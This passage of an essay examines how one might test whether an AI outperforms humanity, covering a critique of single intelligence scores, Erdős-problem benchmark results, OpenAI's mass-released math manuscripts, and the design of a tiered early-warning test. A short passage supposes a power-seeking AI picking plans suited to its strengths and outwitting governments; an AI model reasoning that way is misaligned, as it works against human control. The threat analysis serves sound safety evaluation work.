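Comparing two totals also assumes that ability is a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption. They call it the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent. They see it in Bostrom's description of an AI rising past the human baseline to the combined ability of humanity.

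Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can be excellent in some and hopeless in others. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we are used to its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They call AI "strange" because it is superhuman at some tasks and very poor at others, and can make surprising mistakes even in a field where it excels. An image classifier that is right in a huge range of conditions may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think this shows that the classifier is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that people are.

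To get a single score, somebody would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each matters and choose how to combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that all these choices are arbitrary. One set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible set gives a very different figure.

Suppose, for instance, that an AI does 8 times as well as humanity at proving theorems and twice as well at designing drugs, but only half as well at running factories and a quarter as well at negotiating. The plain average of these ratios is about 2.7, so the AI seems to be well ahead. But a factory that never opens is no use to anyone, however many theorems its owner can prove, so it may be fairer to multiply the ratios, which punishes weaknesses more heavily. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is

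8^0.1 × 2^0.2 × 0.5^0.3 × 0.25^0.4 ≈ 0.66,

and humanity is ahead. Nothing about the AI has changed.

One reason to favor definitions that require superiority in every domain is that weights don't matter if the AI is ahead at everything on the list. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI works differently from the brain. If they are right, such a definition may never apply to any AI.

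The argument is strongest against a measure of intelligence in general. Someone worried about losing control of AI has a purpose for the comparison, and so a reason to weight some tasks more than others. Counting only technologically relevant cognition narrows the set of tasks, but those tasks still have to be weighted, and the comparison can give a different result for research than for planning or factory work.

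Some purposes may also call for a measure other than an average. An AI seeking power could choose the plan that best suited its abilities, while people would have to guard against every possible plan. An AI that was superb at biology and poor at negotiating would presumably choose a plan that relied on biology. Its poor negotiating would still matter if the plan required negotiation, unless it could hire people to do that part. So an AI with a low average score might still be very dangerous, and asking which complete plans it could carry out would be more informative than asking how good it is on average.

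### Open problems

The nearest thing to evidence that an AI can outperform humanity is an AI doing something no human had managed to do. The clearest examples are in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not and people have kept careful records of what they couldn't prove.

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers.

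GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more at a total cost of over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

One of the five had been open since 1931, when Erdős was 18. Take n whole numbers such that every selection from them has a different sum, and call the largest number N. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ. People had found sets with N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can. However small a fraction ε you choose, there are sets with

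N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ.

Astra's results show great speed and an ability to find what people had overlooked. They don't show that it qualitatively outperforms humanity, since nothing suggests that people would have failed with more time or more mathematicians. One of the five problems it solved had been open for 95 years, but few people can have worked on it full-time, and once Bloom had the proof, he followed it and recast it in terms he found more natural. The argument for another of the five turned out to be elementary. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in known methods that everybody had missed.

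The list is also unfair to people. Bloom picked only problems that humans had failed to solve, so humanity scores zero by construction and the few problems AI has solved put it ahead. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe First Proof, a project that favours people because it uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems, and on three of them no system produced a solution that passed.

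By 29 October, people and AIs had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a large release by OpenAI. The total isn't comparable with Astra's two, because nobody outside OpenAI fixed the budget or the number of attempts.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so OpenAI was claiming some progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 families and special cases for another 27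 per cent. They estimate that the average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If the claim is true, one copy of the model can do work that would take an expert months, and a company can run thousands of copies.

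Mathematicians have checked the results more slowly than the model produced them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one of them, which the other two relied on, had a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised another fourteen. About 42 per cent of the main results have a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

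Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

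The checking was still incomplete in late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Sutherland as expecting most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors that could be serious. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

First Proof needed thirty human referees for 39 submissions. At the same rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take more than 550 referees. If AI can produce mathematics faster than people can assess it, a comparison with humanity may be hard to complete even if the AI cooperates.

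OpenAI's release of 722 math papers is very good evidence of scale, and its cost suggests speed. Quality is harder to judge. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who produced one of the results, which is connected with the Riemann hypothesis, would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. But the papers don't solve any of the five remaining Millennium problems (Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

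Earlier results are also mixed evidence on whether an AI can think of things that people can't. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that relied on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. When OpenAI announced ten advances by Astra in August, it said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Buckmaster and Alpöge likewise allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. If an AI gets its central idea from people, the result is little evidence either way.

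Research also involves finding problems to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. None of these tests directly measures this skill. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the problems were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, those problems may be better evidence of originality than any of the proofs in the release.

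### An enzyme and two research projects

The evidence outside mathematics is thinner. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have helped people finish sooner, which would be evidence of speed but not of an AI outperforming people, because the people supplied much of what it worked from. The dispute also shows how hard it will be to separate AI's contributions from people's once scientists use AI for everything.

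In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) kept the AI's work more separate from that of humans. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results of both projects. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

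The agents could carry out the work quickly, but they didn't produce research that experts would accept. This evidence comes from only two projects, the judges had their own answers to the same questions, and both models have had more capable successors since July. Still, the result illustrates Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point well, because a system that can do all the engineering for a research project looks as if it should be able to do the research.

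### What a usable test would need

None of this work compares an AI with a human team under the same conditions. On FrontierMath Erdős, $300 would buy only a few hours of a professional mathematician's time, so people with that budget would almost certainly have scored zero too. They might have done a little better with 72 hours and no limit on spending. Without either limit, mathematicians had already had decades to work on the problems. A test has to specify how much money and time the humans get and who they are, or the result will depend on which limits the reader assumes.

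Nobody can test all of humanity, so a real, coordinated group would have to stand in for it, perhaps the strongest institute in a field. The group should have the best AI tools available before the new system. It should be compared with as many communicating copies of the new system as the owner could run, and testers should record how results improve as they add copies. If ten thousand copies do no better than ten, the owner's data centre matters less than its size suggests.

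The tasks should come from several fields that give people power, including fields such as engineering and planning, where a proof checker can't check the results. Testers should choose the tasks before seeing any results, and include some that people have done privately and some that nobody has done. They should also have the AI find worthwhile problems. Since nobody can defend a single set of weights for the tasks, it would be better to try many sets and report that the AI is superior only if it does better under every reasonable one.

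Adamczewski and Bloom have already collected most of the rules for reporting results. They take four complaints about AI mathematics from the mathematician Terence Tao and add one of their own. Companies announce successes and not failures, they often don't disclose costs, and nobody knows how much human guidance the AI received or how much of a solution was already in print. Different models don't attempt the same problems. FrontierMath Erdős addresses nearly all of these complaints by setting the list of problems, the budget and the software in advance and publishing every result, though it can't fully settle how much of a solution is new.

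Formal checking has a drawback too. When an AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A test that accepts only Lean proofs may therefore underrate an AI, while one that relies on referees will be slow and partly subjective. It is probably best to use Lean where practical and referees for the rest.

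To distinguish quality from speed, testers would also have to give the human group ten times as long, and then ten times as many people, on the tasks it had lost. If the group then matched the AI, the AI's advantage had been speed or numbers, but if the group still fell short, that would be some evidence that the AI was qualitatively better. The testers would have to keep the AI's answers secret until the group finished, which would be difficult if one of them were a cure for a disease or a proof of a famous theorem.

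### Whether the test could give a warning

A test of this sort could give a warning if it had several levels. An AI would first have to beat a good research team, then a large institute, then everyone in a field, and finally the combined researchers of many fields. Suppose an institute does a thousandth of the world's research. An AI that has just matched the institute needs about ten more doublings of its output to match the world. If its output doubles every four months, people have a little over three years of warning. If it doubles every month, they have ten months.

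The calculation fails if the owner buys more computers. An AI that matches the institute using a thousandth of the available hardware could match the world once its owner runs copies on the rest, provided the copies can coordinate. The test therefore has to count all the copies an owner could run, not just those already running.

A test made up only of very hard tasks gives little warning of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, so nobody could have predicted from their scores that Astra would soon solve two of the problems or that 17 would be solved within two months. A test also needs easier tasks, so that scores start to rise earlier. Epoch's other collection of unsolved problems partly meets this need by using mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems into tiers of significance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026),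 although significance isn't quite the same as difficulty.

People could safely use the test to compare proofs or engine designs, but the ability to outwit governments would be as hard to test as it is under an effect-based definition. The AI's results in research therefore wouldn't show what it could do by persuasion.

Timing may be the most practical obstacle. OpenAI's mathematical model was still unreleased when it produced the October results, and nearly eight weeks later mathematicians were still working through them. Outsiders who test models only on release would have learned nothing about this one. Meanwhile, a laboratory could use such a model to build its successor. For the test to give any warning, independent testers would have to run it inside the laboratories on models still in development, and get their results checked before the next model is ready.
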